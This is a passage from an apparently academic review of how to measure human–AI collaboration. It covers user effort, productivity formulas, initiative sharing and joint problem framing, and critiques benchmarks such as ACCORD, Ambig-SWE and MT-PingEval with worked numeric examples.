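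NASA-TLX needs little adaptation for AI assistants because it measures only the human partner, but its known weaknesses still apply. A rating depends on what the person did just before, and nobody has established a "redline" above which workload is too high. Researchers should therefore compare conditions within one study and not treat a score of 65, for example, as high or low in itself. A low score can also be misleading. If the analyst in session B never noticed the wrong definition of "active", they would probably report good performance and little frustration. Researchers should therefore also measure quality independently. They should time the work too, since METR's developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

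### Quality minus cost

Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, adapt the approach of PARADISE to assistants built on language models. They define the cost of a session as

C = user tokens + 0.5 × assistant tokens

User tokens approximate the effort of writing, and assistant tokens the effort of reading. The assistant's tokens count for half because people usually read faster than they write. Repairs have no term of their own, since every correction adds tokens anyway. Productivity is then

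P = z(Q) − z(C)

where Q is the quality of the product and z is the same standardisation as in PARADISE, calculated separately for each task. Suppose that sessions on the analyst's task have an average quality of 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and an average cost of 2,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000.

| | Session A: assistant asks first | Session B: assistant guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 200 + 0.5 × 1,200 = 800 | 900 + 0.5 × 5,000 = 3,400 |
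| z(Q) | (80 − 70) / 10 = 1.0 | (80 − 70) / 10 = 1.0 |
| z(C) | (800 − 2,000) / 1,000 = −1.2 | (3,400 − 2,000) / 1,000 = 1.4 |
| Productivity | 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 | 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4 |

Session A was much more productive than the average session on this task, and session B somewhat less.

Unlike PARADISE, this formula uses fixed weights, with one standard deviation of quality counting as much as one of cost. On the analyst's task, 10 points of quality therefore offset 1,000 units of cost. A mediocre chart with a quality of 60 and a cost of 200 would score 0.8, while an excellent one with a quality of 95 and a cost of 5,000 would score −0.5. A company basing a large decision on the chart should want the excellent one. The productivity score is reasonable for comparing sessions of similar quality, but if someone uses it to choose between a low-cost result and a good one, the trade-off between quality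 and cost will depend on how much the sessions in the sample happened to vary.

Imai and colleagues applied the formula to four tasks. Three came from *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), an environment in which a person and an AI agent share tools and a document. In these, users planned trips, analysed tables of data or wrote the "related work" section of a research paper. In the fourth, 42 university students used GPT-5.1 to form a hypothesis about a large set of chatbot conversations, test it and chart the result. A language model scored the finished work from 1 to 5 using a written rubric. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.68 and 0.74 in the two datasets, while human scorers' scores correlated with each other at 0.81.

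Sessions of equal quality used very different numbers of weighted tokens. Among the travel plans with the top score, the lowest total was 854 and the highest was 60,324, about 70 times as much. The difference is not necessarily all waste, since some users may have been planning more complicated trips.

Longer sessions went with better products on some tasks and worse ones on others. The correlation between quality and session length was +0.55 for related-work sections, +0.27 for travel plans, −0.13 for data tables and −0.48 for charts. Related-work sections probably benefit from repeated suggestions and revisions. For charts, long conversations may have done harm, or users whose analysis had gone wrong may have kept trying to fix it. Either way, a fixed penalty for length would be too harsh on assistants for some tasks and too lenient for others.

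Users' ratings were a poor substitute for measuring their effort. If users minded the extra work, then among sessions of equal quality, those that took more effort should have received lower ratings. Of the six ratings that Imai and colleagues examined, only overall satisfaction in the Collaborative Gym sessions clearly followed this pattern, with a correlation of −0.24. Four showed no clear relation to effort. The sixth, the students' confidence in their result, was higher in sessions that took more effort (+0.41), perhaps because people trust what they have worked hard on.

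These results undermine the way PARADISE sets its weights. A regression on the students' confidence would probably reward an assistant for making them work harder. Even a regression on satisfaction would give effort only a modest weight. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, since people abandon tools they dislike, but a developer can't use it to determine how much effort a session took.

Token counts omit the time a user spends waiting. Imai and colleagues checked that their ranking of sessions stayed similar when they changed the weight on assistant tokens or counted turns instead, but all these measures come from the same log and omit waiting time. Shao and colleagues had professional travel planners use two versions of the same agent, one that required the partners to take turns and one that let either act at any time. Average satisfaction was 3.55 out of 5 with enforced turns and 3.95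 without them, and 70% of the planners preferred the version without enforced turns.

### Who does the asking and the repairing

Effort shifting means moving work from one partner to the other. The assistant's guess in session B moved work to the analyst, but work can also move to the assistant. *Human Tool* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent ran the workflow and called on the person for particular judgements. The agent broke up the task, coordinated the steps and tracked progress, which the user would otherwise have done. Participants reported less mental effort on a creative task, and found the system less burdensome to use on both that task and a planning task.

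Measuring only the total effort can hide such shifts. Suppose an assistant stops testing the code it writes. It produces fewer tokens, so the measured total falls, but the user now has to test the code, probably in a window that the log doesn't cover. A developer who trained an assistant only to lower the total could easily end up with this behaviour. To detect effort shifting, researchers have to record which partner does each kind of work.

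Imai and colleagues did this by having GPT-5.1 label every utterance. Some labels covered grounding, such as acknowledging, clarifying and repairing. Others covered "positive friction", which means deliberately slowing a conversation down by, for example, stating an assumption, pausing to reflect or asking a probing question. İnan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this can make a conversation more reliable, contrary to the common view that a good assistant should be as seamless as possible. The question about "active" in session A is an example of positive friction.

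The analysis compared the 59 sessions with the highest productivity scores with the 59 lowest. Friction was about equally frequent per turn in both groups, but more of it came from the assistant in the productive sessions and from the user in the unproductive ones. Assistants asked probing questions in 44% of their turns in the most productive sessions, compared with 27% in the least productive. (An appendix to the paper gives 51% and 25%.) Users repaired misunderstandings 0.22 times per session in the productive group and 0.83 times in the unproductive one. They also acknowledged or agreed with the assistant about three times as often per turn in the productive group.

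These findings are correlational, and the result on probing is also confounded by session length. Assistants in both groups averaged 1.81 probing questions per session, but their rate was higher in the productive group because those sessions had only about half as many turns. For example, two questions make a rate of 40% in a five-turn session but 20% in a ten-turn one. Longer sessions also contain more tokens, which lowers their productivity scores. Some association between probing rate and productivity would therefore appear even if the questions made no difference.

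Imai and colleagues also found that probing was more common early in productive sessions, but they defined "early" as the first 30%. In a short session, that may be only a turn or two, so an opening question makes up a larger share of those early turns. The result on repairs is somewhat stronger. Users in the productive group made about half as many repairs *per turn* (0.039 against 0.080), so session length doesn't explain the whole difference.

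The benefit of probing also seems to depend on the task. Its rate correlated with productivity for related-work sections (+0.35) and travel plans (+0.24), where users have preferences that an assistant can't guess, but hardly at all for data tables and charts. An experiment could show whether probing helps by randomly assigning users to an assistant that asks questions first or to one that starts work immediately. Until someone runs it, the share of turns with a question describes a session but is a weak basis for training.

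Shao and colleagues measured the division of labour differently, by looking at who took the initiative. They counted an utterance as taking initiative if it directed the work or helped to establish a shared understanding, and had a language model label the utterances. They then calculated the entropy of the two partners' shares, a measure of how evenly the initiative was spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

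where pᵢ is the fraction of initiative-taking utterances that came from partner i. The result is 1 if each partner supplied half and 0 if one supplied everything. A split of 70 to 30 gives 0.88.

In the experiment with real users, 99 people completed 150 sessions, 50 on each task, with an agent based on GPT-4o. The participants also compared the joint product with what a fully autonomous agent had produced from the opening request.

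| | Initiative entropy | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Users who preferred the joint product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.88 | 3.78 | 86% |
| Data tables | 0.74 | 4.06 | 74% |
| Related work | 0.63 | 3.06 | 66% |

Users and the agent shared initiative most evenly in travel planning, but users were happiest with the data table task. In that task, the agent wrote, ran and interpreted most of the code while users thought of new questions. The split was also uneven in the related work task, but that task frustrated users. They often had firm ideas about how to organise the literature and had to give the agent step-by-step instructions.

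The entropy score can't show which partner carries more of the work, because a split of 70 to 30 gives the same score whichever partner has the 70. Researchers who want to know this should report each partner's share. Even then, an equal split is a doubtful target, because an assistant could take more initiative by proposing things the user doesn't want.

### When more effort pays off

The last column of the table suggests that the users' effort improved the product. On every task, most people preferred the product they had worked on to the one the agent made alone. But the comparison is biased towards the joint product. The autonomous agent had only the opening request to go on, while the collaborating agent could learn what the user really wanted. The users were also judging their own work, which may have made them fonder of it. And the win rate doesn't account for the time they spent.

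Results were more mixed with simulated users, where a language model played the user and received hidden information about what that user wanted. Collaboration usually improved the products finished within the 30-step limit, but more sessions ran out of steps. The table shows travel planning results for the better of the two types of collaborating agent, which explicitly chose between working, sending a message and waiting. The last column counts an unfinished plan as zero.

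| | Plans finished | Quality of finished plans | Average over all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o with simulated user | 73.5% | 0.667 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 99.0% | 0.577 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simulated user | 94.1% | 0.682 | 0.64 |

On the stricter average, collaboration helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but slightly hurt GPT-4o. With real people, every session ended in a finished product because the participants made sure of it. The perfect completion rate therefore depended on some rescue work by users, which it doesn't measure.

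Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*, argue that evaluators shouldn't treat the user's effort simply as something to minimise. In one of their scenarios, a data scientist asks an agent to analyse a survey and receives a complete report with hundreds of lines of code. The data scientist misses the wrong assumptions in it because the report is too much to digest. Working through the analysis in smaller steps would have taken more interaction, but the data scientist would have understood the result.

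Shen and colleagues propose plotting how good the product is after each round against the effort that the user has put in so far. A good collaborator should produce a curve that keeps rising, and should keep the user from giving up before it has risen. They reduce the curve to three numbers, each averaged over many tasks:

- overall utility = the highest score in any round
- refinement gain = the highest score − the score of the first draft
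- usability drop = the score when an impatient user gives up − the score at the end of the full session

For example, suppose a chart scores 60, 60, 60, 80 and 75 over five rounds. The overall utility is 80 and the refinement gain is 20. A user who gives up after two rounds without progress leaves with a chart that scores 60. The full session would have ended at 75, so the usability drop is −15.

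The measures count effort as useful only if the product improves. They also account for users who quit early because the assistant failed to keep them. A token count would wrongly treat these users' low effort as a good result.

An earlier version of the paper, *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (2025), tests the measures on Collaborative Gym's travel task. A model based on GPT-4o played the user, whose effort was measured by the number of rounds. The simple agents chose their next action directly, while the planning agents first decided whether to involve the user. Scores range from 0 to 1.

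| | Agent alone | First draft | End of session | Best round | Usability drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.441 | 0.450 | −0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, planning | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.637 | 0.687 | −0.215 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, simple | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.680 | −0.138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, planning | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.665 | 0.681 | −0.232 |
| GPT-4o, simple | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.507 | −0.099 |
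| GPT-4o, planning | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.544 | −0.194 |

Scores improved mostly in the early rounds and levelled off after about five, when further effort by the simulated user added almost nothing. Weaker models also required many more user tokens, but their plans were not correspondingly better. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a fourth model not shown here, Llama 3.1, tended to get stuck in loops.

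The figures also show weaknesses in two of the measures. The simple version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest refinement gain, 0.054, but the worst plans. Its poor first drafts left plenty of room for improvement. Refinement gain also can't be negative, because it uses the best round, which is never worse than the first draft. In three of the six rows, the final plan was slightly worse on average than the first draft, yet the refinement gain is positive in all of them. Unless users can recognise the best version and go back to it, the final score is a better guide to what they receive.

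The usability drop is the most original of the three. For Claude Sonnet 4, the simple and planning agents reached almost the same best score, but planning made the loss from impatience much larger (−0.232 against −0.138). The planning agent took longer to get started, so a user with little patience would leave before seeing the benefit. Positive friction carries the same risk, since early questions may save work later, but only for users who stay long enough.

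The simulation can't show how patient real people are, because a model played the user and it didn't get tired or run short of time. The agents all date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably write better first drafts. These agents' scores matter less now than the method, which researchers could repeat with real users, measuring effort with NASA-TLX ratings instead of the number of rounds.

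### Effort that teaches and effort that repeats

Some effort is easy to classify as waste. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) define user effort as the number of times a user has to insist on a preference, such as shorter answers or step-by-step explanations. They gave 100 simulated users three preferences each and had each one work through 20 problems, one per session, from each of five existing benchmarks. Some agents could keep notes on the user between sessions, and others started afresh each time.

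With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, memory cut reminders from 2.98 to 1.96 per session. The share of problems solved rose from 41.8% to 46.4%, and conversations became slightly shorter. The number of reminders fell fastest over the first five sessions. On medical questions, however, another model needed more reminders with memory than without it.

The rise in problems solved partly results from the study's design. The simulated users ignored any help that came in the wrong style, even if it was correct, so fewer violations almost guaranteed more progress. Real people can use a correct answer that is too long. They may also put up with it silently, in which case their annoyance isn't counted.

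Conversations were also shorter with memory in a small study of 19 people. By the third session, the median conversation on coding problems was 6 turns with memory and 10 without. On a mixture of writing, mathematics and coding, it was 4 with memory and 8 without. But participants were acting out preferences adopted for the study, and they found that a remembered preference worked less well than one they had just restated.

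The count of reminders is narrow, but unlike a count of tokens, it includes only effort that the user would be better off without. A user's tenth request for shorter answers adds nothing to the product, and the user learns nothing from making it, so an assistant that makes the request unnecessary saves work without taking anything away. The same is true of waiting and of repairing errors that the assistant could have caught. Less of these kinds of effort is better, provided that the quality of the product doesn't fall.

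Other effort supplies goals or judgement. A user may need to see a first draft to discover what they want, or examine an analysis closely enough to defend it to a manager. An assistant can make this work easier by asking good questions and showing its steps. If it removes the work altogether, it is guessing at the user's goals or leaving the user responsible for something they don't understand. The sensible test is whether the extra effort improves the product or the user's understanding of it. The correlations reported by Imai and colleagues suggest that the answer will vary by task.

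Minimising effort most clearly defeats the purpose when the user is trying to learn. Shen and colleagues describe a student who gets step-by-step answers to a homework assignment, hands in correct work and does badly on later tests. Imai and colleagues accept the point and argue that in such cases Q should measure what the student retains or can do independently.

That choice can reverse the result. Suppose two students hand in equally good homework. The first copies the assistant's answers, with an effort of 300, and later scores 40 on a test taken without the assistant. The second works through hints, with an effort of 1,500, and scores 75. Assume the average effort is 1,000 (standard deviation 500) and the average test score is 60 (standard deviation 10).

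| | Copies the answers | Works through hints |
|---|---|---|
| z(C) | −1.4 | 1.0 |
| z(Q) from the later test | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Productivity, using the later test | −0.6 | 0.5 |

If Q measured the quality of the homework, the first student would lead by 2.4, entirely because of the difference in effort. With the later test as Q, the second student leads by 1.1. Developers of tutoring assistants therefore need to test students without the assistant after the session before treating short sessions as a success. Some effort is still wasteful in tutoring, such as asking a third time for simpler language, which teaches the student nothing.

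## Measuring how the partners settle what the problem is

An assistant can save the user a lot of typing and still waste the session by working on the wrong problem. Joint problem framing is how the partners settle the goal, the constraints and the criteria of success. For the analyst's chart to be right, they have to agree on what it is for, which customers belong in it and what would make it good enough. Framing is harder to measure than effort because people do much of it in passing, and because partners who only think they agree sound much like partners who do.

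### The joint problem space

*The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving* (Roschelle and Teasley, 1995) followed two 15-year-old boys working with a computer simulation of motion. The boys had to set arrows for a particle's speed and acceleration so that it moved like a ball in another window. They had to find out what the arrows did as they went, so they were working out the problem as well as the answer.

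Roschelle and Teasley call the knowledge the partners came to share a joint problem space. It has four parts: the goal, the current state of the problem, the available actions, and the links between these, such as a belief that lengthening one arrow will speed the particle up. For the analyst and the assistant, the goal might be to show whether the business is growing. The state is a table of logins and purchases, and the actions are ways of filtering and plotting it. The crucial link might be the belief that counting purchases will answer the question better than counting logins.

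Nobody can observe a joint problem space directly. In an earlier chapter, *Constructing A Joint Problem Space*, Teasley and Roschelle (1993) describe collaboration as negotiating and sharing meanings relevant to the task, and they looked for this negotiation in the transcripts. One boy would begin an "if" clause and the other would supply the consequence. The boys described their actions aloud so that the partner could follow, and when one lost the thread, they repaired the misunderstanding before going on.

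Some of this evidence is weaker when one partner is a language model. Developers train these models to continue text plausibly, so an assistant can complete the analyst's sentence even if it is using the wrong definition of "active". The assistant's subsequent work with the data is better evidence.

### Rating a session by hand

A close reading of one pair doesn't produce a score that can be compared across sessions. Meier, Spada and Rummel (2007) aimed to produce such a score in *A rating scheme for assessing the quality of computer-supported collaboration processes*. In their studies, a medical student and a psychology student discussed a hypothetical patient over a video link, and the correct diagnosis required both kinds of expertise.

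Meier and colleagues began by analysing the transcripts of four pairs, which gave them six categories. The categories were so specific to those conversations that two observers struggled to agree on how to apply them to new pairs. They then drew on research into communication and group decisions, including Clark and Brennan's work on grounding, and arrived at nine dimensions. A trained rater watches a recording, compares it with a handbook's description of ideal behaviour, and scores each dimension from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good). Rating an hour of video takes about two hours and requires no transcript.

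| Dimension | What the rater looks for | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sustaining mutual understanding | partners check that they have understood each other | 0.67 |
| Dialogue management | turns pass smoothly | 0.52 |
| Information pooling | each partner draws out what the other knows | 0.42 |
| Reaching consensus | partners weigh the options before deciding | 0.66 |
| Task division | the work has clear steps and a fair split | 0.83 |
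| Time management | partners watch the clock | 0.86 |
| Technical coordination | partners handle the shared tools well | 0.82 |
| Reciprocal interaction | partners treat each other as equals | 0.48 |
| Individual task orientation | each partner is engaged (scored separately) | 0.19 and 0.38 |

The agreement figures are intraclass correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Meier and colleagues cite 0.7 as the level needed for comparing groups. Only the three coordination dimensions reached it. Of the dimensions closest to problem framing, mutual understanding and consensus fell just short, and information pooling fell well short. The figures are rough because a second rater scored only eight of the 40 pairs.

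A more serious weakness is that the ratings had no substantial correlation with an expert's grades of the diagnoses. Complex diagnoses are difficult to grade, so unreliable grades may have hidden a real relationship. The scheme can apparently measure whether people collaborate as they were taught to, however. Pairs who had first watched a model collaboration scored higher on task division and time management than untrained pairs, and people in highly rated pairs were better at describing good collaboration afterwards.

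Several dimensions are no longer useful when one partner is an assistant. Turn-taking is mostly automatic in a text chat, and an assistant that is always polite and never bored would score high on reciprocity and engagement whatever else it did. Mutual understanding, information pooling and consensus are still worth measuring, because each partner has information that the other lacks.

Take mutual understanding in the two chart sessions. The handbook asks speakers to make themselves clear and check that the listener has followed, and asks listeners to show their understanding or request clarification. Meier and colleagues had raters score each recording in three parts and then averaged the results. Plausible scores for the invented sessions would be:

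| | Opening | Middle | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session A: assistant asks first | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1.3 |
| Session B: assistant guesses | −2 | −1 | +1 | −0.7 |

Session B recovers at the end, when the analyst finds the mistake and the partners agree on a definition. The opening's score of −2 depends on hindsight. A rater who scored the opening before seeing the rest would see a request followed by a chart that seemed to fit it, and might well give it +1, which would raise the average to +0.3. Raters of sessions with an assistant therefore need to know what the user meant, or be allowed to revise early scores once the misunderstanding comes out.

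### Testing with scripted partners

Trained raters are too slow for a large international test. The OECD, which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, added collaborative problem solving to PISA in 2015 and replaced the human partners with computer agents. Students read the agents' messages in a chat window and usually chose a reply from about four options. Graesser, Foltz and colleagues say the test used agents because they let the testers vary the group and the situation many times within a short period.

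The test crosses four stages of problem solving with three collaborative competencies, giving 12 skills:

| | Shared understanding | Taking action | Team organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | discover partners' perspectives and abilities | discover what kind of collaboration the problem needs | understand the roles |
| Representing | negotiate what the problem means | identify the tasks | describe the roles and rules |
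| Planning and executing | tell partners about actions | carry out plans | follow the rules, prompt others |
| Monitoring | monitor and repair shared understanding | check results | adapt the team's organisation |

The "negotiate what the problem means" cell is the part of the test closest to the joint problem space. One of its items comes from a unit called Xandar, in which the student and two agents, Alice and Zach, compete as a team in a quiz about an invented country. They are discussing what it takes to win. The student gets credit for agreeing and asking, "what's a good way to do that?" One tempting wrong answer is to repeat that the first team to answer all the questions wins, which sounds cooperative but gets the team no closer to a plan. The item's difficulty is 471, on a scale where the average student in OECD countries scores 500 and about two-thirds score between 400 and 600.

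A later item in the same unit, on noticing that an agreement has broken down, was far harder, with a difficulty of 992. The partners have each taken one subject, and the student is about to start on geography when somebody else answers a geography question. The student has to spot this on the scoreboard and remind the team of the agreement.

In *Utilising technology in the assessment of collaboration*, Shaw and Child (2017) doubt that such a test captures real collaboration. Students pick from ready-made replies, so they only have to recognise when an idea would be useful, never think of one. The outcome doesn't matter to the computer, so the partners have no shared stake in it. Students may also choose whatever sounds collaborative because they know what the test is for. The scoring guide gives this last worry some support, because it attributes the difficulty of two items, including the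 one rated 992, partly to the fact that the correct reply doesn't sound collaborative.

The main reply is an experiment in which real classmates took the place of the agents, reported in *The assessment of collaborative problem solving in PISA 2015* (Herborn, Stadler and colleagues, 2020). Among 386 students, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of partner, although students took more actions with a human one. TUAC, a trade union body that advises the OECD, summarises a related evaluation by the University of Luxembourg, in which the computer test predicted performance with another person moderately well. These results partly answer the worry about artificial partners. They do much less to answer the worry about ready-made replies, because the human partners in the experiment also had to choose from preset answers.

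The preset replies are the bigger of the two problems for testing an assistant, because a model only has to pick the right question from four options, not come up with it. The assistant in session B failed to come up with the right question. The 12 skills are still a useful checklist for assessing free conversation.

### Requests that leave things out

Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had language models write the next turn in existing free-form conversations. They labelled three grounding acts (asking for clarification, acknowledging, and asking a follow-up question) and found that the models mostly wrote as if common ground already existed, producing far fewer of these acts than people did.

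A second study by Shaikh and colleagues, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), examined logs of people using assistants. They built a classifier to label grounding acts at scale, and found that assistants were about a third as likely as people to initiate clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make follow-up requests. Early grounding failures also predicted later breakdowns. Session B fits that pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the missing question caused the breakdown, because a confusing request could produce both.

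*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) comes closer to a causal test. It removes details from programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and an agent either works from the incomplete request or can question a simulated user who has the full description. Interaction improved performance by up to 74% in relative terms, which would be equivalent to a rise from 20% of tasks solved to about 35%.

The models were much worse at telling an incomplete request from a complete one. *Ambig-SWE* therefore scores three abilities separately: detecting that something is missing, asking for it, and using the answer. An agent can fail at any of them, and a single success rate would not show which. In session B, the assistant may have been able to use a definition of "active" but failed to notice that it needed one.

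### Preferences that appear or change during the session

*Ambig-SWE* assumes that the user already knows everything the agent might ask about. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel-booking agents, also covers preferences that a user forms or gives up along the way. It has 100 scenarios in each domain and a simulated user with strict rules about when to reveal each of four kinds of preference:

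- Unstated: the user knows what they want, such as a shoe size, but mentions it only if the agent asks.
- Flexible: the user would accept less, and admits this only once the agent reports difficulty.
- Unachievable: nothing on offer satisfies the preference, and the user names an alternative only when the agent explains this.
- Triggered: the preference doesn't exist until the agent mentions something relevant. A runner may not know about carbon-fibre plates until the agent describes a shoe that has them.

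An agent can uncover an unstated preference by asking a direct question, but the user has no answer yet when the preference is a triggered one, so the agent has to show them what is available. The table gives average scores on finished tasks, where 1 means the agent satisfied every preference of that kind.

| | Unstated | Flexible | Unachievable | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
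| Shopping, GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Shopping, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Travel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Travel, GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Travel, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Even the strongest agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of scenarios. The tested models are from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

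The columns are not strictly comparable, because a flexible preference earns partial credit even when the agent misses it. An agent that missed half of them and earned 0.5 for each miss would score 0.75, so the high scores in that column partly reflect the scoring rule. The very low shopping scores for triggered preferences are based on only about 35 such preferences across the 100 scenarios. In travel, where they were five times as common, Claude and DeepSeek did slightly better on them than on unachievable ones, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that triggered preferences are the hardest everywhere.

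The scores are also a flawed measure of framing. DeepSeek sent the user no message in at least half of the shopping tasks it finished, yet it satisfied 71% of the unstated preferences. Evidently, many products have the right features by default, or the agent guessed well. A benchmark of this kind needs a baseline from an agent that is not allowed to ask questions, so that only improvement over that baseline counts as evidence of asking well.

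### When more turns don't help

If conversation helps partners to frame a problem, they should do better when they have more chances to respond to each other. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tests this with games in which two language models each hold private information, such as a picture or a list of people, and must combine it to find the answer. The games fix the number of tokens and vary the number of turns. Each player gets 128 tokens, either in a single message or, in the 16-turn version, in eight messages of 16 tokens.

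With the total fixed, extra turns should never hurt, because the players could split their long messages into short pieces and ignore the breaks. Any gain from extra turns should come from using the partner's replies to decide what to say next. Eisenstein and colleagues call a game level-*k* interactive if *k* messages of limited length are enough to raise the expected score above a chosen threshold. They looked for games that needed at least two, so that one player couldn't succeed by sending a summary and leaving the other to answer.

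They ran 1,000 examples of each game with five models:

| Game | What the players must find | Effect of more turns |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | which of two positions came earlier in a game | some improvement for Gemini models without extended reasoning; the weaker models stayed near chance |
| Picture questions | the answer to a question about two images, one held by each player | mostly flat |
| Choosing a photograph or shape | which image the partner is describing | worse for every model |
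| Mutual friend | the one person on both lists | clear improvement |

On the picture questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with extended reasoning fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16. Without extended reasoning, its score rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, so extended reasoning and asking a partner may partly substitute for each other.

The models did worse at choosing images mainly because they stopped too soon. Given 16 turns to identify a photograph, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average, despite instructions to continue until it was sure. Each turn contained so few tokens that a model that stopped early had very little information to base its choice on. Newer Gemini models showed similar trends.

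Players in the mutual-friend game mostly named one person per turn until they hit on a match, so more turns gave them more guesses. A simple program that proposed people at random also improved with more turns, and with 16 turns it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. The improvement therefore doesn't show on its own that the players were building a shared picture of the problem.

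People do this kind of task well. In an earlier study with the same sets of photographs, human pairs succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, using an average of about 60 words per pair. The comparison is loose because the people spoke aloud, had no limit on turns and could not answer "no match". However, they also had more pictures to choose from.

These games test only part of joint problem framing. The goal and the form of the answer are fixed in advance, so the players must share facts about the current state but never decide what would count as a good result. Making that decision is part of the analyst's problem, and an assistant could do well at every game here and still not ask what the chart is for.

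### Smooth agreement and useful detours

Stopping early can look like efficient teamwork. Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026) argue in *Alignment-Process-Outcome* that partners who agree easily may settle on a mediocre solution because neither gives the other a reason to look further. Partners who misunderstand each other at first may explore more and end up with a better one.

Li and colleagues picture a task as a disk, with the problem at the centre and every possible finished solution on the rim. Distance from the centre represents progress, and direction represents the kind of solution the partners are heading towards. Two partners in full agreement travel straight outwards and arrive quickly, but they may arrive at a poor solution. Backtracking moves them towards the centre again, which looks like lost progress but may let them take a better direction. Li and colleagues therefore want researchers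 to report the quality of the result together with the efficiency of the route and its shape (advances, branches and reversals).

No experiment supports Li and colleagues' argument that process and outcome are separate. They deduce it from the independence of distance and direction on a disk, but they chose the disk, so their deduction doesn't show whether process and outcome are independent in real sessions. The weaker claim that easy agreement is poor evidence of a good result has better support. It is consistent with the image games and with the study by Meier and colleagues, which found no link between process ratings and diagnoses.

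The difficulty in measurement is telling a useful detour from a wasted one. The handbook by Meier and colleagues offers a start. Under "reaching consensus", partners should reopen a decision only in the light of new information. Suppose the analyst agrees to count logins, sees in the chart that most of them last two seconds, and switches to purchases. This detour was useful because the first chart gave the analyst the reason to switch. In session B, the analyst also returns to the definition of "active", but the assistant could have learned the definition by asking at the start.

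The categories in *ACCORD* make much the same distinction, which a simple count of reversals misses. A reversal caused by a triggered preference is part of finding out what the user wants, while one caused by an unstated preference that the user would have given if asked is avoidable work.

### Counting questions and checking answers

An assistant that asks many questions isn't necessarily helping to frame the problem well, though counting questions would be the easiest way to score joint problem framing. Meier and colleagues rejected similar counts for human pairs because a high count can mean the collaboration is failing, as partners who talk constantly about how to organise the work may be unable to agree on it. Imai and colleagues reported a link between probing questions and productivity, but it varied by task and partly reflected session length.

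*ACCORD* in effect tests whether it helps for agents to ask more. A second condition prompted the agents to consider before every step whether they were uncertain about the user's preferences and, if so, to raise it with the user. The task score below is the average share of preferences satisfied, with unfinished tasks counted as zero. The message counts come from finished tasks only.

| | Messages to the user | Task score |
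|---|---|---|
| Travel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.5 → 7.5 | 0.81 → 0.82 |
| Travel, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.7 → 8.4 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| Shopping, Llama 3.1 70B | 4.6 → 10.2 | 0.46 → 0.39 |
| Shopping, GPT-5.1 | 3.2 → 2.3 | 0.67 → 0.69 |

Claude sent two-thirds more messages in travel planning for almost no gain. DeepSeek's score collapsed because it used up its conversation allowance and finished only 57% of the tasks, down from all of them. GPT-5.1 sent fewer messages and did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. If more messages meant better collaboration, three of these four agents would have improved, but two of those three became much less useful.

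Checking how the answers changed the work is more informative than counting questions. Suppose a third assistant asks the analyst about the chart's colours, title and size, but guesses what "active" means. It has asked three questions, compared with one in session A. A researcher can test each question by returning to the point in the log where the assistant asked it, supplying a different plausible answer, and letting the assistant continue. If an assistant asks about "active" but produces the same chart whatever the analyst says, it ignored the answer. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the researcher has to repeat each version several times and compare averages.

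A change in the work also has to be a change for the better. The value of a question can be written as

V = Q(with the answer) − Q(without it)

where Q is the average quality of the product, judged by what the user wanted. Suppose the chart scores 80 with the right definition and 20 with the wrong one, and the assistant would guess correctly 60% of the time. Without the question, the average is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56, so the question is worth 24 points. If asking about colours raises the average from 79 to 80, that question is worth 1 point, and probably less than the analyst's trouble in answering it.

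The average matters because a good question sometimes changes nothing. If the analyst in session A replies with the definition the assistant would have guessed, the chart is the same as it would have been without the question. The question was still worth asking because the assistant's guess could have been wrong, but a researcher who looked only at that session would score the question as useless.

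Such reruns are practical with an assistant but were not with pairs of students, who would remember the first attempt. The user is still a person, though, and the analyst's later messages no longer fit the conversation once the answer changes. The researcher must therefore either stop at the assistant's next draft or have a simulated user carry on. Stopping there is safer, and the answer to a question about what the problem is should usually affect that draft first.

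## Measuring recovery from errors

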